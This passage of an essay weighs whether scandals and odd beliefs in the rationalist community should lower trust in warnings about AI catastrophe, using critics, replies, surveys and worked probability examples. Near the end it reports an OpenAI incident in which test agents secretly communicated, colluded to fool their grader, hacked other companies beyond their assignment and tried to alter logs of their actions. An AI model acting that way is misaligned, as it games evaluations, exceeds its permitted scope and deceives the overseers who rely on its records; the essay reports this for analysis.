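His other argument does concern the believers. He asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes what he calls the inside view questions them about their evidence, and after an hour may be completely persuaded. Someone who takes the outside view notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, however good their arguments sound. Cegłowski thinks that AI risk looks bad from the outside too. Many believers are extremely clever and can out-argue him,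 but he has learned that he is easily persuaded. Late-night radio once convinced him, as he drove home, that a UFO was about to abduct him.

Most of the rest of Cegłowski's argument is about how the belief affects those who hold it. He says they multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities and conclude that nothing else is worth working on. They also acquire a god, a devil and an urgent need for money. He says they gain status among themselves by having more outlandish ideas, and some call less effective people "non player characters", after the background figures in video games. His favourite complaint is about "AI cosplay", in which he thinks powerful believers in Silicon Valley are trying to acquire the six abilities that Bostrom says a machine would need to take over the world. His main example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

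Cegłowski was criticising what he took to be the mainstream, rather than fringe episodes in the usual sense. His examples are executives, investors and the general manners of a subculture. The talk came before the killings and doesn't mention the basilisk.

The effects he describes are weak evidence about whether the belief is true, because a person who correctly thought the fate of the world depended on his work would probably become self-important too. The effects are better evidence about how far to trust someone who already holds the belief. If it gives him status, friends and a sense of purpose, he will find it hard to give up, and a listener learns less from the fact that he still holds it.

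The comparison with a cult depends on which groups one compares. Cegłowski opens with the physicists who asked, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He calls this a legitimate concern and says they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. But an outsider who ignored the physics would have seen unusually clever people at a secret desert site, wondering whether their own invention was about to end the world. To that outsider, they would have looked quite a lot like the visitors in robes. The two groups differ in the quality of their reasons, which someone has to examine.

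### The institute's reply

In January 2017, Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which addresses each of Cegłowski's objections in turn. In reply to the objection about Hawking's cat, Gray writes that a program with an internet connection can hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier.

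Gray agrees with the outside argument that people should lower their estimate of an idea that looks crankish, but he thinks appearances matter much less once they have heard the arguments. He also thinks AI risk does well even on appearances, and names ten computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as evidence.

Gray also proposes that a good objection should be more persuasive against false claims than against true ones. A critic can make a personal attack on a clown whether the clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, but the objection "that implies 0 = 1" works only against the second claim. Gray thinks that outside arguments usually fail this test. In his example, if Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat fed much of the developing world, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, everyone could have dismissed him by pointing out that almost nobody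 ever does.

The Borlaug example weakens Cegłowski's argument less than it seems to. If one in a thousand people who say they will save a billion lives is right, a listener who dismisses them all will be correct 999 times in a thousand, but the one mistake could mean a billion deaths. The outside view is therefore a reasonable guide to how much to believe such a claim before examining it, but it doesn't justify everyone ignoring the claim. The clown test has a similar limit, since a listener who can't do arithmetic can't use the objection about 0 and 1, and Goldman's novice is in that position.

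In answer to the charge of cosplay, Gray agrees that it is dangerous to treat people as pawns, but says he sees no clear sign that people who work on AI alignment do so more than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians. Neither man has figures for this comparison. Gray adds that spending on nuclear safety should not depend on whether people liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilárd's temperament surely had no bearing on the size of the danger, but it would have been relevant to a government deciding whether to put him in charge of the money.

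### Refusing to be persuaded

Cegłowski took his main support from the other side, in Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. The essay explains how Alexander came to ignore convincing arguments about the Bronze Age. As a young man he read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and it convinced him completely. The rebuttals then convinced him too, as did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only by reading other cranks, who were about as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another. One might trace Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, for example, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these writers had to be wrong and all of them had convinced him, he decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what the professors said.

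Alexander thinks that most people should refuse to act on strange arguments most of the time, because otherwise any fluent salesman or politician could talk them into anything. People who lack this defence are dangerous to themselves and sometimes to others. He mentions a finding that terrorists are disproportionately well educated and that many are engineers, and suggests that a clever engineer may never have learned to distrust arguments he can't refute. Such an engineer might act on a strong case for terrorism, while a more ordinary person would dismiss it because you can prove anything with arguments.

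This suggests how a strange episode could be evidence about judgement. If somebody does something terrible because a long abstract argument seemed to require it, that person evidently lacked the defence. If a community trains its members to act on whatever they cannot refute, the episode might be a sign of a weakness they all share, including those who predict what AI will do. A critic would have to show that the training exists and that it contributed to the act. Alexander himself reports that even the cleverest people he knows have "a commendable tendency not to take certain ideas seriously". He gives the example of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, which nobody he knows can refute and nobody fully lives by.

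The essay helps Cegłowski less than he supposed. Alexander concluded that he should follow the people with professorships on subjects where he couldn't trust himself, not that he should reject every strange claim. In 2016, a reader applying this rule to AI would have found many unworried experts, but that had changed by 2024. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. A reader who can't judge the arguments and defers to the professors should now take the warning fairly seriously, although most of those surveyed were not predicting that it would come true.

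Alexander is also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. But they are also more likely to become cranks, and an outsider cannot easily tell a crank from someone who has found a real error.

### Pinker and the long chain of assumptions

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge of poor judgement more precise in an email exchange that Richard Hanania, a political writer, published in 2023. *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a Marginal Revolution post whose author called Pinker harsh but largely agreed with him, reproduces the key passage. Pinker says that people who worry about an AI catastrophe share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. They start with a couple of assumptions, he says, and add one doubtful step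 after another until they are far beyond anything experience supports. He calls this an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on brainpower.

Cegłowski had made nearly the same complaint seven years earlier, saying that people who confidently reach preposterous conclusions through long abstract reasoning "are the wrong people to be running a culture". Pinker infers the habit from the arguments themselves rather than from any scandal, and mentions membership only in passing. In Goldman's terms, he alleges a bias that a whole field shares, and if he is right, counting the field's members won't correct for it.

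This charge is serious because small doubts about each step multiply. But the length of a chain depends partly on who describes it. A critic can make any forecast look improbable by dividing it into more steps, and the prediction that everything will be fine has steps too. Somebody has to find a way to control machines cleverer than people, every important developer has to use it, and it has to keep working. An outsider who suspects a bad habit should check whether the critic has also counted his own assumptions.

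On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that "we can't be trusted because we live 'unconventional lifestyles'" and that Alexander and others feared AI only because they were male. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling such events a spectator sport in which the audience rewards clever insults. He apologised for any accidental offence, said the accusation puzzled him, and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He still thought most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, but wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

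Pinker sided with the defenders on the question of conduct. In his letter, he asks people to judge what the worriers say rather than how they live, and he claims to have done so himself.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, Alexander (2026) promises to answer Pinker's arguments and then to impugn his honour, because he regards Pinker's public writing on AI as dishonourable. Alexander had earlier objected to personal attacks, but here he also makes an opponent's conduct part of his case. That conduct is Pinker's public commentary on AI, which is much more relevant to the subject than people's love lives.

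Alexander's best evidence is Pinker's track record. According to Alexander, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI systems would become much more intelligent than they already were. In 2022 both men joined an argument about why OpenAI's language model GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that current models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of flowing liquids.

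Goldman would recognise this as the right kind of evidence, because a layperson who could not have judged the predictions in 2022 can easily judge them now. On this subject, Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong. But whether the next model would be better was close to a yes-or-no question, and Goldman notes that people can get those right by luck. Alexander could also be right about how capable AI would become and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

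Alexander uses the same history to make an argument with fewer steps. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, he writes, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the machines will surpass people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superhuman machines are a fantasy, but it covers only the first part of the forecast. Pinker could accept it and still doubt that such machines would have dangerous goals or be able to take control.

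In November, Pinker turned to Alexander's own predictions. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and that *AI 2027* gave 2027, then about six weeks away, as the single most likely year. Events will test this forecast as they tested Pinker's. In the passage Pinker quotes, however, the killing happens in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's timetable more than against its ending.

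*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a commentary written in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". It also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what kind of thing the machine is, which people can settle, if at all, only by studying machines.

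### Duncan's reference check

Ian Duncan's essay of 16 September 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, is the fullest recent attempt to use the community's history as evidence. Duncan argues that the loudest warnings about AI come from a 25-year-old internet subculture whose members think they reason more clearly than everyone else. He describes a Harry Potter story that drew recruits, workshops that former participants call coercive, and an AI institute that promoted a plan to breed smarter children. He also covers the Zizians and a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy and found admirers among billionaires.

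Duncan says the people he describes form a social scene, in which friendship, money, sex and romance connect the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them. He doesn't allege a conspiracy, but he writes that former members of the subculture staff the organisations that decide what "AI safety" means, and that those organisations are now asking the public to trust them. The last part of the essay is headed "Who checks the checkers", and by his account the people who check the companies' work are too close to the people who do it.

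A month later he answered the obvious objection. The opening section of Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, is headed "A reference check is not an ad hominem". This is a fair point, since an employer who calls an applicant's old manager is not committing a fallacy. But employers usually ask whether the applicant was honest, worked well and admitted mistakes, and they would learn little about these from his religion or his wedding. By that standard, Duncan's material on who funds, employs and lives with whom belongs in a reference check. So do the complaints about the workshops, if they show how leading members treat people who disagree with them. The fan fiction and the community's winter solstice ceremony do not, because plenty of people with excellent judgement have odd hobbies and moving rituals.

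Duncan still sees dangers in AI. He worries about cheap AI-powered attacks on fragile computer systems, and about a few companies using public fear to shut everyone else out of the technology. His distrust of the people giving the warning has led him to a different view of the danger, which readers also have to assess on its own evidence.

### Whether conflicts of interest would be enough

Duncan's question about the checkers can be answered without citing any strange episodes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of supposedly independent organisations that test AI systems. He says its members have close ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations and the movement of staff between employers. He illustrates the problem with a story about two rag dolls, Andy and his sister Ann, who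 start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an organisation to evaluate AI companies, funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating Ann's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with as many shares as he gave up.

According to Bak-Coleman, the forum's rules would not reliably catch such a case. They miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and they are lenient about family, friends and colleagues. They also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if it writes a harsh report. Nobody in his example holds an unusual belief or belongs to a subculture, so the case for independent checks doesn't depend on either. Similarly, a reader of the cancer drug studies could see the need for independent trials without knowing anything about the oncologists' private lives.

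Conflicts of interest don't show which way a judgement is wrong, though. Andy has a reason to say his sister's product is safe. A charity that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to say AI is dangerous, and someone who moves between the two may feel both pressures. Critics who cite money as proof that the danger is exaggerated assume that only one of these pressures applies.

Alexander offers three replies to the claim that the warnings are a commercial plot. Researchers without company ties are as worried as those with them, as the survey of conference authors suggests. The leaders of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before there was an industry. And such a plot, he writes, would be "incredibly dumb". These replies are strong against the theory that people invented the danger to sell a product, but weaker against Duncan, who is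 worried about a shared social world as well as shared money. An academic with no shares in Anthropic may still have taken her opinion from the same few writers, and a leader who believed in the danger before he had a company may have learned about it from the same people.

Evidence that opinions in this scene are less independent than they look could therefore distinguish Duncan's case from Bak-Coleman's. Strange episodes are a poor way to find that out. A researcher could instead ask AI scientists where they first came across the argument, which objections they considered and whether anything has changed their minds. Duncan's material on money, jobs and friendships would make a good case that outsiders should check the work, even without the killings, the fan fiction and the sexual history. Those episodes alone would show that some people in the scene behaved badly or believed odd things,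 but not whether others had reached their views about AI by copying them.

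## The case for giving fringe episodes limited weight

People who give fringe episodes limited weight think an episode can remove some or all of the support that a group's word gave to its warnings about AI, but does not weaken those warnings any further. Similarly, a patient who learns that a clinic has been overcharging people may trust it less and still go for the scan it recommended.

### Admitting the fault and keeping the belief

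In February 2021 the New York Times published an article by the technology reporter Cade Metz about Scott Alexander and the rationalists. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, read it as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, and he agreed. He wrote that if you teach people that they can think for themselves about important questions, some of them might think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

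Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz and was unhappy with the article. He found no false statements in it, but thought it left out facts that would have changed a reader's impression. Several rationalists had been right about covid in early 2020, and later about masks and airborne spread, before health authorities reached the same conclusions. Metz had told him that this early success was part of his reason for writing the article. Aaronson also thought that the same habits of mind could lead people out of extremism, and said that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Donald Trump.

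The rationalists' record on covid is the kind of evidence Goldman recommends. But Aaronson chose successes much as Metz had chosen embarrassments, and he had no count of the rationalists' mistakes. He also didn't know how many people the movement had led into extremism or how many it had led out of it.

The LessWrong user Viliam asked what the community should learn from the Zizians, and at first he could find no lesson. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran the reasoning workshops that some of them attended, had interviewed people before admitting them, and he could not see which warning sign it had missed. But he distrusted this answer because rationalists had already denied responsibility for Sam Bankman-Fried, and a second denial about another scandal seemed to him too much of a coincidence.

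Other users then pointed Viliam to an interview that Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, gave to the news site Open Vallejo. She said that she had tried to keep the group's alleged leader out of a 2018 summer fellowship, and that an admissions committee overruled her. Viliam changed his mind and concluded that the community could have done better, partly by listening to her. Someone who remembered pushing for the admission replied that they had since learned to leave such judgements to others.

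Everyone in this exchange was learning about the community's judgement of people. The committee misjudged an applicant, which is some evidence that it was bad at assessing applicants and perhaps at listening to a worried colleague. It is weaker evidence about how well anybody there could assess a neural network, since plenty of good scientists are poor judges of character. A reader assessing a group's warning should therefore ask how reliable the group is on the subject of that warning.

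People's demeanour is an even weaker guide. Wennerberg complains that safety researchers discuss extinction in calm, heavily qualified prose, and says he would be out of his mind if he believed what they do. He finds the protesters of Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, more convincing, but thinks their activism has driven them "a little bit mad". If people seem insincere when calm and unhinged when distressed, no demeanour could count in their favour, and readers may as well ignore demeanour altogether.

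### From an episode to the claim

An episode affects belief in an AI catastrophe in three steps. It changes the reader's estimate of how reliable the group is, which changes how much weight the reader gives the group's warning, which changes how likely the reader thinks a catastrophe is. The numbers in the following example are invented to illustrate these steps and are not estimates.

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 20% chance before hearing from the group, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the group is reliable. A reliable group would give the warning with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An unreliable group would give it with probability 0.5 either way. The reader doesn't know which kind of group this is, so the probability of hearing the warning is an average over the two:

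$$P(\text{warning} \mid \text{true}) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

$$P(\text{warning} \mid \text{false}) = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.29$$

The likelihood ratio of the warning is 0.71/0.29, or about 2.45. The prior odds were 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 2.45 to 4, and the claim's probability rises from 20% to about 38%.

The reader now learns of an episode that an unreliable group is twice as likely to produce as a reliable one. The odds that the group is reliable fall from 7:3 to 7:6, a probability of about 54%. With 0.54 in place of 0.7, the two probabilities of the warning become 0.66 and 0.34. Their ratio drops to about 1.95, and the claim's probability falls to about 33%.

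The episode has lowered the probability that the group is reliable by 16 percentage points, but the probability that the claim is true by only 5. A government that wanted to be 60% sure the group was reliable before giving it a role in policy would have given it one before the episode but would now refuse. That government would still have most of its earlier reason to worry about AI.

More damning episodes lower both figures further:

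| How much likelier the episode is from an unreliable group | Chance the group is reliable | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 70% | 38% |
| 2 times | 54% | 33% |
| 5 times | 32% | 27% |
| 10 times | 19% | 24% |
| 100 times | 2% | just over 20% |

The right-hand column never goes below 20%. If $r$ is the chance that the group is reliable, the likelihood ratio of its warning is

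$$\frac{0.5 + 0.3r}{0.5 - 0.3r}$$

This is never less than 1. It equals 1 at $r = 0$, which returns the reader to 20%, and 4 at $r = 1$, which raises the claim's probability to 50%. With these inputs, the group's word can add at most 30 points, so an episode can take away at most 30. Where a real episode belongs in the table depends on its likelihood ratio, which is hard to estimate.

### What the 20% floor assumes

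Lost trust can push the claim's probability below 20% if an unreliable group is worse than uninformative. For example, an unreliable group might pick its causes to annoy the experts, and so give the warning with probability 0.3 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false. Its warning would then count against the claim once the group's reliability fell below one third. At a reliability of 10%, the claim's probability would be about 14%. Few groups are likely to behave this way, because being dependably wrong takes nearly as much knowledge as being dependably right. A critic who thinks AI safety researchers are an exception needs to explain how they came to be dependably wrong.

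The calculation also assumes that the episode bears on the claim only through the group's reliability. This is a good assumption for a murder but not for scientific fraud. If the reader's original case for the danger rested partly on experiments the group had faked, the reader would have to drop those experiments too, and the 20% would fall.

In practice, the most troublesome assumption is that the group did not influence the 20%. Few people now encounter the idea of an AI catastrophe without some influence from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or someone who has read them. A reader who would have started at 10% without that influence has a floor of 10%, and a critic may fairly say that many readers have never worked out their own floor. The reverse mistake is to count the same people twice, by starting at 20% because of their books and then treating their latest warning as new evidence.

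Critics can also double count. When a group makes a claim that a reader finds unlikely, the reader has a reason to trust the group less. In the example, a reliable group would give this warning 32% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, so the warning alone lowers the probability that the group is reliable from 70% to about 60%. The 38% figure already reflects this drop, so someone who adds the strangeness of the claim to a list of embarrassing episodes counts it twice.

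### Other people who give the warning

Readers depend less on any one group if other people give the same warning for their own reasons. The best-known candidates are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

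Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. He also worries about dangers unrelated to runaway machines. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that people pay too little attention to how companies might use AI to build monopolies, or how politicians might use it to keep their opponents out of power. This makes it a little harder to believe that he simply adopted his opinions from LessWrong.

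The second edition of the report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to review drafts. The report is much more cautious than Hubinger's September posts in discussing "loss of control", in which AI systems escape human control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree widely. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

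The report lists three conditions for losing control of AI systems: they must be able to undermine that control, tend to use that ability, and have the opportunity. According to the report, the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but well below the level required. It also said that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could not yet work independently for long enough. That was out of date by July, when groups of agents were running their own projects for days. But even if trusted completely, the report gives reason to prepare for the danger and does not show that it is likely.

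*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, graded the experiments behind loss-of-control scenarios and found only "weak plausibility" so far. It attributed the grade to immature tests and warned against reading it as a sign of low risk. The review therefore gives little support to people who are worried, though sceptics can't cite it as reassurance either.

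### What the surveys measured

Most of the evidence about ordinary AI researchers comes from surveys, and the results depend heavily on the question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation with links to the AI safety community, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

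Since 85% of those invited did not take part, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people dropped out when they reached the questions about risk. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the headline figure can't have come just from people who were already worried. But these respondents had hardly considered the question, so their 5% may be a poor forecast. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates, but thinks they are enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

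Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people to put a probability on extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts tried several wordings and got medians of 5% or 10% each time, which shows that the exact phrasing mattered little. But every version mentioned extinction, so this doesn't fully answer his objection.

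O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided the problem by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%), and another 4% named AI alignment and control. Asked about the overall balance, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks.

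The two surveys could both be right, even though they appear to conflict. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The answers to the open-ended question are good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

This second survey also had a lower response rate. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had published on AI and its applications. The team reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4% of the invitations, and AI Impacts quotes this lower rate when it compares the two surveys. Neither side is neutral. O'Donovan and his colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public, and they criticise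 the earlier survey partly because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it.

A more extreme case shows how much a survey's result can depend on who takes part. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

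Both large surveys are also old for this field. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites already showed more concern than the 2023 one. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But people can want a slowdown because of jobs or fraud, so this result doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe.

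### What the employees signed

In a July letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government for tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They probably know better than most outsiders how fast the work is going.

The open letter from frontier lab employees makes a narrower claim than its signatories' reputations might suggest. It warns that AI development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but never mentions extinction, according to the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that this was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was wise because it allowed more people to sign, but it also means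 that a signature reveals less about what the signatory expects. He also quotes a first-day count showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees had not signed, though many of them may never have considered it.

Some of the signatories have been more specific under their own names. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. He was criticising his own lab as well as its rivals, which makes the statement more credible than praise would have been. But it is a judgement about the state of research, and he did not estimate the probability that anyone would die.

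### Shared funders, friends and texts

Critics answer that many of these witnesses are less independent of the rationalists and effective altruists than they look. Aaronson complained, in Yudkowsky's defence, that the New York Times had failed to mention that recognised AI experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the AI safety movement. But if Russell learned part of the argument from Yudkowsky, the two men aren't independent witnesses.

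The same problem comes up elsewhere. The 2023 extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety, which is part of the same network. The International AI Safety Report has writers from Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which both grew out of effective altruism in Oxford. Nearly half of the early signatures on the July letter were from Anthropic, where Yudkowsky's ideas have had some influence. After Coxon resigned, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has helped to shape AI safety research for years and has written for LessWrong's readers for much of that time. The reporter, Tom Chivers, has also written a book on the rationalists.

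The invented figures from earlier can show how much this matters. Suppose a second group gives the same warning and the reader thinks it, too, has a 70% chance of being reliable. If the two groups judge independently, their likelihood ratios multiply:

$$2.45 \times 2.45 \approx 6.0$$

This raises the probability of the claim to about 60%. If the second group behaves like the followers of Goldman's guru, the probability stays at 38%. If the second group instead copies the first half the time and judges for itself the other half, then once the first group has warned, the second will also warn with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.71 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.33.

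| How the second group reaches its view | Claim after both warnings | After an episode that halves the odds that the first group is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 54% |
| Copies the first group half the time | 45% | 39% |
| Always copies | 38% | 33% |

An independent second warning adds 22 points, while one that is copied half the time adds only 7, so the copying removes about two thirds of the second warning's value. Independent support also makes the reader's confidence less vulnerable to the episode. With that support, the claim is still at 54% after the episode, well above the 38% that the first group alone could justify before it.

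Real dependence is harder to measure than this. Russell knew enough to reject Yudkowsky's argument if he had found a flaw in it, so by Goldman's standard his agreement carries some independent weight. Bengio and his co-authors also trace the idea to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who raised the possibility of losing control of machines long before LessWrong existed. The International AI Safety Report had help from prominent sceptics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology". Dietterich was a senior adviser. They may not endorse every sentence, but their involvement makes it less likely that the report simply repeats one community's opinions.

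Few people are both well informed about AI catastrophe and unconnected to the others who study it, though Hinton is one of the better candidates. The AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject are probably the least influenced by rationalist writing, but they are also the least informed. The people who have studied it longest mostly know each other, work for the same few organisations and have read the same essays.

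### Incidents that do not depend on trust

Some evidence about AI comes from incidents rather than opinions. In the break-out that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its agents hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

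OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a test of hacking skill in which some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together to fool the program that graded them. About 700 joined an attack, many of them even though they recognised that it went beyond their assignment. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, with some small successes.

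A critic could question the investigators' independence and the reliability of their analysis. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, used to work at Open Philanthropy, and the Effective Altruism Forum republished her reflections on the case. OpenAI supplied the data and had the right to remove confidential material from the report. METR accepted no payment but used free computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

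These are good reasons to want a second investigation, but they should hardly change a reader's confidence that the attack happened. Suppose a reader thinks METR has a 30% chance of being wrong about that, and OpenAI's own admission has an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that both are wrong is 0.6%. If an episode raised the first figure from 30% to 46%, as in the earlier example, the chance that both are wrong would rise only to 0.9%. Even a reader who ignored METR completely would be 98% sure the attack happened. Hugging Face could also check the story against its own systems, and it had no obvious reason to help OpenAI invent a break-in.

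The reaction of people with other interests also carries some weight. Sam Altman, a leading advocate of rapid AI development, called one incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said OpenAI had paused its own model training because of it.

Trust matters more when people interpret the incident. The Decoder, summarizing OpenAI's first account, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but the METR investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked. In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last. Readers can accept her account of what the agents did without sharing that opinion.

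Inferring a risk of catastrophe from the incident also takes judgement. If such an attack is twice as likely in a world where the claim is true as in one where it is false, it raises the claim from 20% to 33%, the same figure that the group's warning supported after the damaging episode. A sceptic might put the ratio close to 1, because poorly supervised agents will cheat on tests whether or not their successors can overpower anyone. But that disagreement would be about machines, and experiments could settle part of it. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them or review the findings. If companies agreed, readers who distrust METR could ask someone else to examine the same records.

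## How episodes are selected and counted

Outsiders hear about a fringe episode because somebody noticed it and thought it worth repeating. Anyone who searches a large enough group for bad behaviour will find some, so a collection of true stories can make almost any group look sinister. A reader can't learn anything about the group from these stories without knowing how many people are in it and how the stories were chosen.

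### True stories without a rate

Scott Alexander made this argument in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It begins with a long list of news stories about cardiologists. One performed more than 500 unnecessary operations for money, another hid a camera in an office bathroom, and a third hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admits that he chose cardiologists almost at random, because one had recently yelled at him, and that he knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else.

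Alexander took the name of the fallacy from Alyssa Vance, who describes it as using a problem common to every group to attack one group in particular. China has more than a billion people, so even if only one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer has over a million true examples to use. Those examples would not show whether Chinese people rob more often than anyone else.

Alexander's main real example is the "war on police". When he wrote, 58% of likely American voters believed there was one, although that year was on course to be one of the two safest for police officers since 1887, measured by deaths in deliberate shootings. The United States has so many officers that newspapers could have reported roughly two murders of officers a week even if criminals killed them at no higher a rate than they killed other people. Alexander suggests asking whether the rate has risen, whether it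 is higher than in comparable groups, and whether it still seems frightening once calculated. He asks the same questions about stories of sexual harassment among Silicon Valley programmers, which resemble some of Duncan's material.

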